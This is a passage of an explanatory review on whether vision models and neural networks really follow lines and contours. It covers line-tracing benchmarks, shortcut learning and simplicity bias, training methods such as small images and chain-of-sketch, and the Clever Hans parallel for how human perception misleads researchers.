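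The spiral scores in the table above come from models that answered directly, without reasoning. When the researchers switched on reasoning, GPT-5.4 gained 55.5 percentage points on the tight spirals, which would raise its score from 20.3% to about 76%. Most of the other models gained little.

GPT-5.4 used about 500 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) on a loose spiral and 3,443 on a tight one. On a loose spiral it described the line from dot to dot, but on a tight one it tried to work out how many rings there were and how they joined. Some of the gain may therefore come from geometry that works on spirals but would fail on an irregular line.

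Telling the models how to trace a line made no substantial difference. Hong and colleagues tried instructions written by a person and instructions that each model wrote for itself after seeing an example. The models' own instructions were largely correct, with steps such as starting at the marked point and staying on the connected line, but the models did not follow them reliably.

### Losing the line at crossings

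*TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) describes a more specific weakness. Each of its 6,192 basic images shows one continuous line made of straight segments, with a coloured marker at every corner. The model is given the first marker and the number of markers, and has to list them in order along the line. The images vary in how often the line crosses itself, how winding it is and how many corners it has.

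Gemini 3.1 Pro listed every marker correctly in 82.3% of the images, GPT-5.4 in 78.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 12.8%. Accuracy fell sharply where the line crossed itself. GPT-5.4 got the whole stretch before the first crossing right 96.6% of the time, compared with 99.5% for equally long stretches of lines that never crossed themselves. In a separate set of images, grey distractor lines near the path caused a smaller loss that grew as the model passed more of them.

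Petrova and colleagues argue from this that many models can follow a path but lose their place when two continuations look plausible. They call this "unstable visual grounding" and suggest that the models don't look back at the image closely enough at such points. The drop at crossings is well supported, but the evidence for the suggested cause comes mostly from earlier research on attention in other models. The stretches before the first crossing also averaged only about three markers, so those results alone are weak evidence about long paths.

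GPT-5.4 did better on TraversalBench than on Hong and colleagues' circuits, even though the circuits have no crossings. A line can be hard to follow without crossing another if the two run close together. A circuit contains about seven identical-looking wires, whereas a TraversalBench image has a single line whose separate parts are kept some distance apart.

Extra reasoning had mixed effects in this test as well. On 480 of the harder images, GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that reasons at length, scored 57.5%, compared with 47.3% for the ordinary version. The Pro version answered for only 60.4% of the images, but 95.2% of those answers were right. The unanswered images may have been harder, so more time would not necessarily have raised its score to 95%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower on a setting that used more than twice as many reasoning tokens.

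Results on other drawings are less consistent. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, tested models on puzzles chosen because young children can solve them. In one set of line-following puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%. In another set, called "Connect the Lines", Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 31.6%. Adults scored 100% on the first set and 89.5% on the second. Both sets are small, but Gemini 3 Pro's scores differ too much between them for sample size to explain, so testing one kind of drawing is not enough to judge whether a model can follow lines. Chen and colleagues also found that models often switched lines at crossings. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) attributes such failures to a broader weakness in step-by-step visual processing.

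### A shortcut or an unreliable attempt?

A model can score low because it relies on a shortcut that no longer works or because it traces the line unreliably. If the cue behind the shortcut is removed, a model that relies on it will fail even on simple lines, while a model that traces unreliably will still succeed on easy ones. The two problems need different remedies. A model that traces unreliably might improve if it checked each step.

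| Change or measurement | Colour matching | Guessing a nearby component | Unreliable tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wires in one colour | Falls to chance | No change | Some loss at crossings |
| Component further away | No change | Large loss | Some loss |
| More crossings | No change | Little change | Clear loss |
| Dots listed along the wire | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | Right up to a hard point |

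Gemini 3 Flash's score of 76.7% on the circuits is good evidence against both shortcuts in the table, because neither would produce a correct list of dots. The jumps are also evidence against them, since a model that switches wires and then continues along the new one still gives an answer that fits a real wire.

However, a model could produce both results by always moving to the nearest dot it has not yet listed. The dots are evenly spaced along each wire, so the nearest one will often be on the same wire. The same rule could get many of the easier stretches in TraversalBench right. Running the rule on both sets of images would show how well it scores. Placing the dots so that the nearest one is often on another line would make the rule unreliable.

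The experiment with loose dots is evidence against this rule, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B. A model that considered only the positions of dots would do equally badly whether or not lines joined the neighbouring dots, but accuracy was 99% without those lines and 28% with them. The model's answers therefore depended on the lines. This doesn't show that the model followed them, because a model can tell a dot on a line from a loose dot by looking only at the dot's immediate surroundings.

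A model may also combine strategies, for example by tracing the easy part of a wire and then guessing a nearby component when it reaches a crossing. Berman and Deng's best models could have done this, and a list of dots would help show whether they did.

### Later models, code and image tools

ActiveVision's *Active Vision Benchmark* has 85 questions of 17 types and tries to block many of these alternatives. Some tasks involve following a long curve or a chain of arrows. The design rules call for decoys and detours, so that guessing from the start and end points gives the wrong answer, and for more detail than a model can write down accurately after one look. They also call for soft, irregular lines that standard image-processing code handles poorly.

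GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5.4, solved 10.6% of the questions and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Letting models write and run their own image-processing code closed only part of the gap. These scores also cover tasks such as searching a whole image or comparing thicknesses, so they don't measure line following alone.

Code has helped more on other images. Aigazine reports that SWE-Vision, which has a model write Python programs to examine an image, scored 64.4% on BabyVision, compared with 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. These too are overall scores. When Chen and colleagues instead asked three image generators to trace the answer on the picture, all three scored 0% on mazes and on "Connect the Lines", although a generator could fail here because it draws inaccurately.

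If a model writes a program that follows a wire pixel by pixel, the system as a whole has followed the wire, even if its vision network cannot. This may be enough for someone who only needs to know where the wire goes. Testing the network's own vision requires switching such tools off, especially on drawings as clean as Hong and colleagues' circuits, where the wires never touch and a short program that follows connected pixels would be enough. If the wires crossed, the program would also need a rule for which way to continue, and in a photograph of tangled cables it would first have to identify which pixels belong to a cable.

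## Training networks to use the whole image

A program that follows a line is easy to write, but getting a network to learn such a procedure from labelled images is much harder. A network may rely on local cues for any of three reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Possible reason | How to check | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The network cannot represent the global procedure | Work out suitable weights by hand, or prove that none exist | More layers, or a layer that runs repeatedly |
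| Training does not find the procedure | Accuracy is low even on the training images, although suitable weights exist | Smaller problems, or a target for each step |
| The images do not require the procedure | Accuracy is high on new images from the same program but falls on altered ones | Removing the easier cue, or making it unreliable |

The reasons can also combine. For example, a network may settle on an easier cue partly because the global procedure is hard to find.

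### Simple cues crowd out better ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made each image by stacking two small pictures, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either picture was enough to identify the class. Four widely used convolutional networks learned to classify these images perfectly.

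The researchers tested which picture the networks used by replacing either the digit or the photograph with one from a randomly chosen image. Accuracy dropped to chance when the digit was replaced but didn't change when the photograph was. The networks were just as confident when the photograph contradicted the digit. The photographs were still informative, as one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

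Shah and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simple rules. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if all large values belong to one class and all small values to the other, and six if the classes alternate in seven bands.

In a second experiment, one simple feature predicted the right answer 95% of the time, and many seven-band features predicted it every time. Small networks trained on these data scored about 95% on new examples, but fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. When the simple feature was absent from the training data, the same networks learned the banded features and scored 100%. The networks could therefore represent the better rule and learn it through training, but the presence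 of the simple feature had prevented them from learning it.

Neither combining several networks nor training on adversarial examples led the networks to use the banded features. This suggests that the most direct remedy is to remove the simple cue from the data.

It is less clear how far these results apply to contours, because nobody has counted how many straight pieces the rule "follow the outline all the way round" needs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because there was no rigorous general definition of a feature. They provide one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

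### How easily a network can extract a cue

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, they used images 224 pixels wide, each with a circle and a square at random positions. The colour of each shape was a cue to the class. The square's colour indicated the correct class 90% of the time, while the researchers varied the circle's size and how often its colour was right.

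Even an ideal classifier would make some use of both colours. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how closely a classifier's answers followed the circle, minus how closely they followed the square, and compared a trained ResNet-18 with the best possible classifier:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{best}}$$

When the colours of the circle and the square were equally predictive, the network relied too much on the larger circle, and this bias grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

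Both shapes were plain patches of colour that could appear anywhere, so neither position nor complexity explains the preference. The experiment shows that a network may favour the worse of two cues simply because of size. It doesn't compare a local cue with a global one, because a small part of the image is enough to see either colour.

In related experiments with lists of numbers instead of images, linear networks were relatively unbiased. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias, and adding more layers increased it. Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. If feature 1 is more available than feature 2, the network is biased towards it when

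$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2, \qquad \mu_i = \Phi^{-1}(\rho_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the availability of feature $i$, $\rho_i$ is the probability that it gives the right answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A cue that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has $\mu = 3.09$. By this condition, the network will be biased towards the less reliable cue if that cue is more than about 2.4 times as available as the other. The condition gives the direction of the bias but not its size, so we can't use it to work out how much accuracy would fall.

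A designer who cannot remove a cue may be able to make it less available. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds pasted onto backgrounds that often matched the type of bird. Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds improved when they enlarged the bird, hid parts of the background or removed its colour.

Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice than in these definitions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. With several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later than another.

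### How reliable the cue is early in training

Park and colleagues tested whether a cue's reliability matters early in training. They overlaid textures on small photographs of objects from ten classes and varied the probability that the texture matched the object. They trained two convolutional networks on these images, then fine-tuned the networks on images whose texture strongly predicted the class. The table shows the average results on conflict images, where the texture belonged to a different class from the object. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

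| Textures that matched early on | Object named, before fine-tuning | Texture named, before fine-tuning | Object named, after one epoch | Texture named, after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 100%, degraded images | 0% | 98.1% | 0% | 99.8% |

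With ten classes, a match rate of 10% means the texture carries no information about the class. At 75%, the texture contradicted the class in one training image in four, but the networks still classified about three quarters of the conflict images by texture. Degrading the images didn't help as long as the texture still predicted the class.

Training first on images with uninformative textures clearly reduced the networks' reliance on texture, but the benefit almost disappeared after one epoch of fine-tuning. After 48 epochs, every network classified every conflict image by its texture. In the same researchers' simpler test with four shapes, the benefit lasted to the end of training. The texture overlays were artificial, and natural textures might have different effects.

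The best result before fine-tuning was 30.5%, which is low but better than the 10% expected from guessing. These networks had learned to ignore the texture but not to recognise the objects well, so removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended strategy.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked a network as it trained on coloured handwritten digits. The network first learned to use the colour and only later relied mainly on the digit. Random noise in the images strengthened the colour shortcut, while smaller training batches, which make each update less regular, weakened it. Their explanation assumes that separate parts of the network handle the digit and the colour, which may not hold in general.

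Longer training might therefore help if the shortcut fails on enough of the training images. It could not help in Park and colleagues' fine-tuning, where relying on texture gave almost perfect scores on images like those in training.

An approach that takes less compute is to retrain only the part of the network that holds the shortcut. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether such a part exists. They trained some blocks of layers on images with a misleading cue, such as a digit in the corner that usually indicated the class, and the other blocks on images without it. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Early layers contributed mostly by picking up the misleading cue, and later layers by losing useful features. The pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that they doubt a fix aimed at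 particular layers could work in general.

### Two procedures for finding the inside of a curve

Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, examined all three possible reasons on one task. Each image shows a closed curve that never crosses or touches itself, made of horizontal and vertical runs of pixels. The network has to mark every other pixel as inside or outside the curve. There are more than $10^{47}$ possible curves for a 32 × 32 pixel image, so a network can't memorise them all.

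One way to solve the task, called ray crossing, is to draw a straight line from the pixel to the edge of the image and count how often it crosses the curve. The pixel is inside the curve if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

A horizontal ray may run along part of the curve, which makes it unclear what to count as a crossing. To avoid this, we can imagine the ray running between two rows of pixels, and count the places where the curve passes from one row to the other:

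$$n_{i,j} = \sum_{v \ge j} X_{i,v}\,X_{i+1,v}$$

Here $X$ is 1 for pixels on the curve and 0 elsewhere, and $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column. If the curve comes up from below, runs along row $i$ and goes back down, it adds 2 to the count, which doesn't affect whether the count is odd or even. If it comes from above and leaves below, it adds 1.

A small feedforward network can do this exactly. Its first layer detects the vertical pairs of curve pixels, and the next layers add them up along the row. These layers use dilated convolutions, whose kernels skip pixels, so each layer can double the distance covered, and six layers are enough for a row of 42 pixels. The last two layers compute whether the total is odd or even. For each even number, three units together produce 1 if the total equals that number and 0 for any other whole number. A row of 42 pixels requires 63 of these units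 for each pixel.

The other procedure is colouring, also known as flood filling. Mark the border of the image as outside, then repeatedly spread this mark to neighbouring pixels, stopping at the curve. Whatever remains unmarked is inside. Villalobos and colleagues give a recurrent network for this with one hidden unit per pixel:

$$h^{t+1} = \sigma\!\left(q\Big(\sum_{k} h^t_k - 5X - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)$$

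The sum covers the pixel and its four neighbours, and $h$ is 1 for pixels marked as outside. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and the large number $q$ makes the result almost exactly 0 or 1. If a pixel is not on the curve and at least one of the five pixels is outside, the expression in brackets is positive and the pixel is marked as outside. If the pixel is on the curve, the $5X$ term keeps the expression from being positive even when all five pixels are outside, so the colour cannot spread across the curve.

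At each step the network uses only a few pixels, but repeating the step can spread the mark any distance. Recurrent networks with a single layer could follow long paths in Pathfinder in the same way. The convolutional LSTM, a more complex recurrent network, can carry out the same procedure with one 3 × 3 kernel. The architectures commonly used for segmentation can therefore represent an exact solution.

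### Near-perfect on one family of curves

Villalobos and colleagues then tested whether networks learn such a solution from examples. They used three families of curves in images of 42 × 42 pixels:

- Polar curves are irregular shapes drawn around a centre, with up to 24 corners.
- Spirals form long, winding corridors.
- Digs are rectangles with slots cut into them.

Each training set had 95,000 images, and every test curve differed from every training curve in at least a quarter of its pixels. An image counted as correct only if the network got every pixel right, apart from those on the curve.

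On new polar curves, a network with dilated convolutions, a two-layer LSTM and a UNet were right almost every time. A one-layer LSTM did much worse, as did a version of the ray-crossing network with a single kernel as wide as the image. Both could represent an exact solution, but they were just as inaccurate on their training images, so training had failed to find one. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's second layer helps by giving training more ways to reduce the error.

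The successful networks also did well on spirals when trained on them, but failed on families of curves they had not seen in training. Even within the polar family, the dilated network and the two-layer LSTM failed on curves with more corners than in training. All the families use lines one pixel wide, with no colour or shading, so an unfamiliar drawing style is unlikely to explain these failures. A network that had learned the colouring procedure would need the same small operation for any of these curves.

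Training on two families together did not reliably help. The UNet and one version of the two-layer LSTM did worse on digs after training on both polar curves and spirals than after training on polar curves alone. The dilated network lost more than six percentage points on polar curves and spirals, even though it was almost perfect on the training images.

Pretraining on photographs did not solve the problem either. DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network at the time, correctly segmented 36.58% of images from the two families it was fine-tuned on, but only 2.18% from digs, a family it was not fine-tuned on. The researchers retrained only the last layer, so the result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning the whole network could achieve.

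To see what the networks had learned, Villalobos and colleagues looked for the images that most strongly activated particular units in the dilated network. Some units responded to close parallel lines, and others to the empty space in the middle of a spiral. The two-layer LSTM spread its mark outwards from the border and also in both directions from the curve. Spreading from the curve cannot work in general, because a small patch of the curve isn't enough to tell which side is outside. The networks had learned rules that worked for the training curves, and they didn't need better rules to fit those curves.

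### Training on small images

Villalobos and colleagues trained recurrent networks on smaller images to make the colouring procedure easier to learn. Training a recurrent network means tracing each error back through all its steps, which is difficult when there are many. In a smaller image, the colour reaches every outside pixel in fewer steps. The trained network can then run for more steps on larger images.

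If the images are too small, however, there aren't enough different curves. The researchers give lower bounds of 13 curves for 7 × 7 pixels and 213 for 9 × 9. They tried seven image sizes, from 8 × 8 to 42 × 42, using a new family of curves drawn by a random walk.

The best size was 18 × 18 for the two-layer LSTM and 14 × 14 for a simpler recurrent network. Both networks then got at least 80% of the 42 × 42 images right in each of the three original families, none of which they had trained on. When they trained on random-walk curves at 42 × 42 instead, they got less than 40% right on spirals and digs, so the improvement didn't come just from the new family of curves.

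Pictures of the LSTM's output at successive steps show the outside region growing from the border and stopping at the curve. They are good evidence of the procedure, but they cover only a few examples. The LSTM's internal activity looked different from that of the network with hand-made weights, so it had learned a different way to carry out the colouring. The learned version also makes mistakes that exact colouring would not, and running the networks for more steps did not correct them.

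Small images might also help for another reason. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes transformers that decide whether two points in a graph are connected from a list of connections instead of a picture. With $L$ layers, the networks in its analysis can follow paths of up to $3^L$ connections. Training on graphs with longer paths led them to rely more on heuristics, and removing those graphs reduced that reliance.

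A long spiral could have a similar effect, because if working out the colour takes more steps than the network runs in training, only some other rule can fit the image. But at the best image size, networks trained with more steps generalised worse. This fits better with the researchers' own explanation, that networks are hard to train through many steps, though both effects could contribute.

Showing the simpler recurrent network the correct result of each step makes the task easier still. Each colouring step depends on six yes-or-no values (whether the pixel is on the curve, and whether it and its four neighbours are marked as outside), so there are 64 possible inputs. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the network got more than 99% of images right in every family. But it learned the step perfectly in only about 40% of attempts, and the LSTMs could not learn it at all.

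### Drawing the intermediate steps

Chain-of-sketch training, developed by Lotfi and colleagues, also gives a network intermediate targets, but as drawings. In the cycles task, the network has to tell one long cycle from two shorter ones. The drawings show colour spreading from the rightmost dot along the lines in both directions until it fills that dot's cycle. Any dots left uncoloured belong to a second cycle. In a maze, the colour spreads from the starting cell.

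Vision transformers with 22 million to 632 million parameters stayed at chance on all five tasks without these drawings. In the simplest version of the method, the network has to produce the finished drawing as well as the answer. Large enough transformers then learned four of the tasks and failed only on the fifth, which has tangled curves.

This version adds only one layer, which produces the drawing, and keeps the rest of the network the same. A large transformer could therefore already represent a solution to those four tasks, but training on the answers alone had not produced one.

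A single finished drawing is easier to learn than the answer, even though the network still has to work out the whole cycle at once, because parts of the drawing are easy. During training, the network first learned to colour the rightmost dot, then its two neighbours, then the dots beyond them. Once the network has learned one part, the next has a low globality degree, meaning that it needs only a few patches.

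Lotfi and colleagues compare this to a known result about functions of many variables, each equal to 1 or −1. Suppose a network has to learn the product of 5 unknown variables out of 100. It has to find the right set among about 75 million possibilities. But if the target is

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$$

it can find $x_1$ first, then $x_2$, and so on, with at most 100 candidates each time.

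The finished drawing helped networks learn problems like those in training, but not larger ones. For these, Lotfi and colleagues split it into a series of frames and trained a network to produce one frame from the last:

$$M(f_t) = (f_{t+1},\ \text{answer},\ \text{stop or continue})$$

The network $M$ takes only the current frame $f_t$ as input. Earlier frames are unnecessary because the coloured part of $f_t$ already shows how far the colour has spread. The rule for extending the coloured part is the same at every step, so a network that has learned the rule can keep applying it to a problem that needs more steps than any in training.

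The table compares the two methods on problems harder than those in training. Both methods scored at least 99.5% on problems like the training ones. Chance is 50%. The figure for cycles is an average over several sizes.

| Task | Training problems | Harder test problems | One finished drawing | Each frame from the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 12 dots | More dots | 64.8% | 88.2% |
| Rectangular maze | Short routes | Long routes | 54.4% | 99.8% |
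| Circular maze | Short routes | Long routes | 63.0% | 96.9% |
| Counting photographs in a row, odd or even | 2 to 4 photographs | 5 photographs | 48.6% | 82.2% |

The step-by-step network trained on more drawings, which alone could explain its advantage. To check this, Lotfi and colleagues trained another network to produce all the frames at once. It had the same drawings as targets but scored 64.8% on the larger cycles, no better than a network trained on only the finished drawing. This is strong evidence that the advantage came from producing each frame from the previous one. A network that produces all the frames at once also has a separate output layer for each, so it cannot produce extra frames when a problem needs them.

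Small errors can build up when a network works from its own drawings, so during training the researchers gave it a correct frame half the time and its own drawing the other half. It scored 88.2% on larger cycles, compared with 85.2% when trained with correct frames only and 80.9% without the stop signal.

### What the remedies cost

Training on small images doesn't require anyone to show the network each step, but the researchers still supplied much of the knowledge. They chose networks that repeat a local operation and searched for a simple recurrent design that worked. They also started the LSTM with the border already marked as outside, which is the first step of colouring. The scores above 80% come from the best of seven image sizes, and someone with only one family of curves to test on might not know which size to choose.

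The method also depends on being able to solve small images the same way as large ones. This holds for curves because the colouring rule never changes. The method would be harder to apply to object recognition, where a smaller image may lose the parts that identify the object. Training on fragmented outlines doesn't require a known procedure, but it is less certain to teach a network to use overall shape.

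Chain-of-sketch training works with a general-purpose transformer, but needs much more information about the solution. The program that generated the images also had to solve each problem and draw the frames. Each task had a million training images. Producing each frame from the last roughly doubled the training time compared with producing one finished drawing, and in one maze task, producing all the frames at once took about 20 times as long. The project used about 160,000 hours of GPU time. However, the step-by-step method often worked with much smaller networks, and researchers can see from its drawings where a solution goes wrong.

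Few existing datasets come with suitable frames. Lotfi and colleagues suggest using videos of people solving visual problems, or asking multimodal models to produce the drawings from a few examples. But a video may not break the solution into steps that a network can learn one at a time.

An ordinary program can solve clean drawings of curves or mazes, so these training methods would be more useful on images where the parts are hard to recognise. The task with rows of photographs is slightly closer to this, because the network had to recognise cars and aeroplanes as well as count them. But the photographs were arranged in a regular grid, and the researchers had decided in advance which steps the network should draw.

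## How human perception misleads researchers about a model's strategy

People can see at a glance whether a clean outline is closed, but not how segment lengths vary across 14,000 drawings. Training gives a network no reason to favor closure over segment length as a cue. Researchers who judge a task by how it looks to them can therefore miss solutions that no person would use.

In their essay for The Gradient, Borowski and Funke say they were surprised when the network learned the closed-outline task almost perfectly, and again when it coped with curved outlines and extra edges. They also write that the local cue in the drawings was difficult to anticipate from a human perspective.

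Funke and colleagues expect that people would do well on all 15 altered sets. Someone who predicted the network's results from their own perception would therefore have expected it to do well on all of them too, but its accuracy fell on eight.

The same habit can affect the whole study. A researcher chooses a task because people solve it by looking at the whole shape, and then changes features that people notice, such as the colour of the lines. The researcher sees nothing in the drawings that would prompt a change to the length of the flankers' segments. If the network passes, the researcher's first explanation is that it looked at the whole shape, as a person would.

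### Clever Hans

In 1904, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans was famous for answering questions about arithmetic, dates and music by tapping his foot. A commission found no trickery, and Hans also answered correctly when people other than his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, questioned him. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained how the horse did it.

Pfungst first compared how Hans did when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present knew it. When the questioner could see the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When only the horse could see it, he was right in 8% of 49 tests. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

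The investigators next tested how the horse was getting the answer. With large blinders on, Hans was right in about 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort from them could not explain the difference.

Earlier tests with smaller blinders had misled several observers. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of these correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner. The accuracy across these and the 25 tests in which Hans really could not see the questioner was about 53%, which made it look as if he did not need to see anyone.

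Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. In all, 26 such tests gave similar results. As with the transformer that matched colours, the explanation had predicted a particular wrong answer.

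Schillings, who also worked with Hans, tried to distract the horse with movements and failed, so he concluded that Hans was not using visual signs. But he had tried the wrong movements. Hans ignored sideways movements of the head and all movements of the hands, even towards a pocket full of carrots. A researcher can make the same mistake by altering images in ways that leave a network's cue intact.

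Von Osten believed that the horse Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind. When he tested this by covering the horse's ears or blocking the sound, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he left a way for the sound to get through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers even when the horse's hearing was supposedly blocked. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, since von Osten's expectations could affect his own movements and therefore the horse's answers.

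A researcher's posture cannot influence a network in this way, but a designer's expectations do affect which images the network sees. A cue in those images remains even when no researcher is present, so automating the test is not enough to remove it.

### Simple rules that look like motives

Spectators also saw personality in the way Hans tapped. If the questioner's head moved slightly late, Hans had already begun to lift his foot again, and the change of direction looked like hesitation. If the questioner stayed slightly bent after the signal, Hans added a vigorous tap with his other foot, which looked like confidence. Pfungst learned to produce both effects at will.

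Funke and colleagues illustrate this habit with the vehicles from Valentino Braitenberg's book of thought experiments. The vehicles follow simple rules, but to an observer they appear to act out of fear, aggression or love. One has a light sensor and a motorised wheel on each side, and each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side. If a lamp is on the left, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings to the right, as if afraid of the light. If each sensor is wired to the opposite wheel instead, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up, as if attacking it.

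Covering the first vehicle's left sensor would help test whether it is afraid of lamps. Only the right wheel would then respond to light, so the vehicle would turn left even when the lamp was on the left. A frightened animal with one eye covered would probably not turn towards the danger. Watching the vehicle avoid lamps for longer would not settle the question, because fear and the wiring would produce the same movements. A claim that a network "understands" closure needs the same kind of test, in which understanding and a simpler mechanism would produce different behaviour.

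### Sufficient and necessary mechanisms

A mechanism is sufficient for a task if a system can do the task by using it, and necessary if no system can do the task without it. Whether a particular network or person uses the mechanism is a separate question. If researchers infer that a network integrates contours because people solve the same task that way, they have assumed that contour integration is necessary.

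Funke and colleagues give the example of the rotating-snakes illusion, a still pattern that appears to turn. In 2018, Watanabe and colleagues reported a network that reproduced the illusion. Its mechanism cannot be the one people use, because people need small eye movements or blinks to see the motion and the network has neither. Reproducing the illusion in a network is therefore not enough to identify its cause in people.

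One model that solves a task without a certain mechanism is enough to refute the claim that the task requires it. ResNet-50, for example, solved same-different problems without feedback. However, the claim has to specify the images and the score. BagNet-33 scored about 90% on the closed outlines using local cues, but that does not show that local cues are enough to reach ResNet-50's 99.95%.

### The recognition gap

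Human perception can also lead researchers to exaggerate how much people and machines differ. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest part of a photograph from which people could still recognise an object. If at least half the people named the object, the researchers made smaller versions by cutting the picture down by 20% towards one corner or lowering its resolution by 20%. They repeated this until they reached a crop that people could recognise but whose smaller versions they could not. The recognition gap is the drop in accuracy at that last step:

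$$\text{recognition gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{minimal crop}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{smaller crop}}$$

If 90% of people recognise a pair of glasses in the minimal crop and 20% do in the smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine-vision models on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on features and processes that are "not used by current models and that are critical for ...".

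The models were at a disadvantage because the crops came from the point where people's accuracy dropped sharply. Ullman and colleagues also told Funke's group that their average included only pairs in which more than 65% of people recognised the minimal crop and fewer than 20% recognised the smaller one. This selection guaranteed a human gap of more than 0.45 for every pair, but no similar rule applied to the models.

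Suppose a network recognises a pair of glasses in a crop 60 pixels wide but fails completely at 48 pixels, while people succeed at 20 pixels and fail at 16. The network's recognition drops as sharply as people's, but at a larger size. If researchers test it on the 20- and 16-pixel crops, chosen because human recognition drops between them, the network fails on both and the measured gap in its accuracy is zero.

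Funke and colleagues therefore used a network's own predictions to select its crops. They started with photographs to which BagNet-33 gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.5. At each step, they made smaller or less detailed versions and kept the one with the highest probability for that class. They stopped when every version fell below 0.5. On the photographs from the earlier study, the average gap was 0.99.

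| Who chose the crops | Who was tested on them | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.71 |
| People | Earlier machine-vision models | 0.14 |
| BagNet-33 | BagNet-33 | 0.99 |

The two studies also calculated the gap differently. Ullman and colleagues subtracted the accuracy on the worst of the smaller crops, while Funke and colleagues subtracted the accuracy on the best. The second definition gives a smaller gap, so it cannot explain why the network's gap was so large.

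A more serious problem is that the scores measure different things. The human score is the share of people who named the object. A single person usually either recognises it or doesn't, so the figure of 0.71 shows that most people lost the object at the same step. The network's score is its own confidence, and networks are often overconfident. With two classes, the probability of the correct one is

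$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the evidence for that class over the other. If $z$ falls from 1 to −1 between two crops, $p$ falls from 0.73 to 0.27, a gap of 0.46. If all the evidence were nine times as strong, the network would give exactly the same answers, but the gap would be more than 0.999. The difference between 0.99 and 0.71 is therefore no evidence that the network is more sensitive than people.

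The figure of 0.99 is also based on very few of the original photographs. Of the ten, one had no suitable ImageNet class, and BagNet-33 reached a probability of 0.5 on only three of the other nine. But the researchers also tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs, about 60% of which met this threshold, and again found a large gap.

BagNet-33 was a practical choice because it can process images as small as 33 × 33 pixels. But it only adds up evidence from small patches, and recognition might decline more gradually in a network that combines distant parts of an image. BagNet-33 also differs from the models in the earlier study, so the choice of crops may not explain all of the gap's rise from 0.14 to 0.99. To isolate the effect of the crops, researchers would need to measure BagNet-33's gap on the ones chosen by people.

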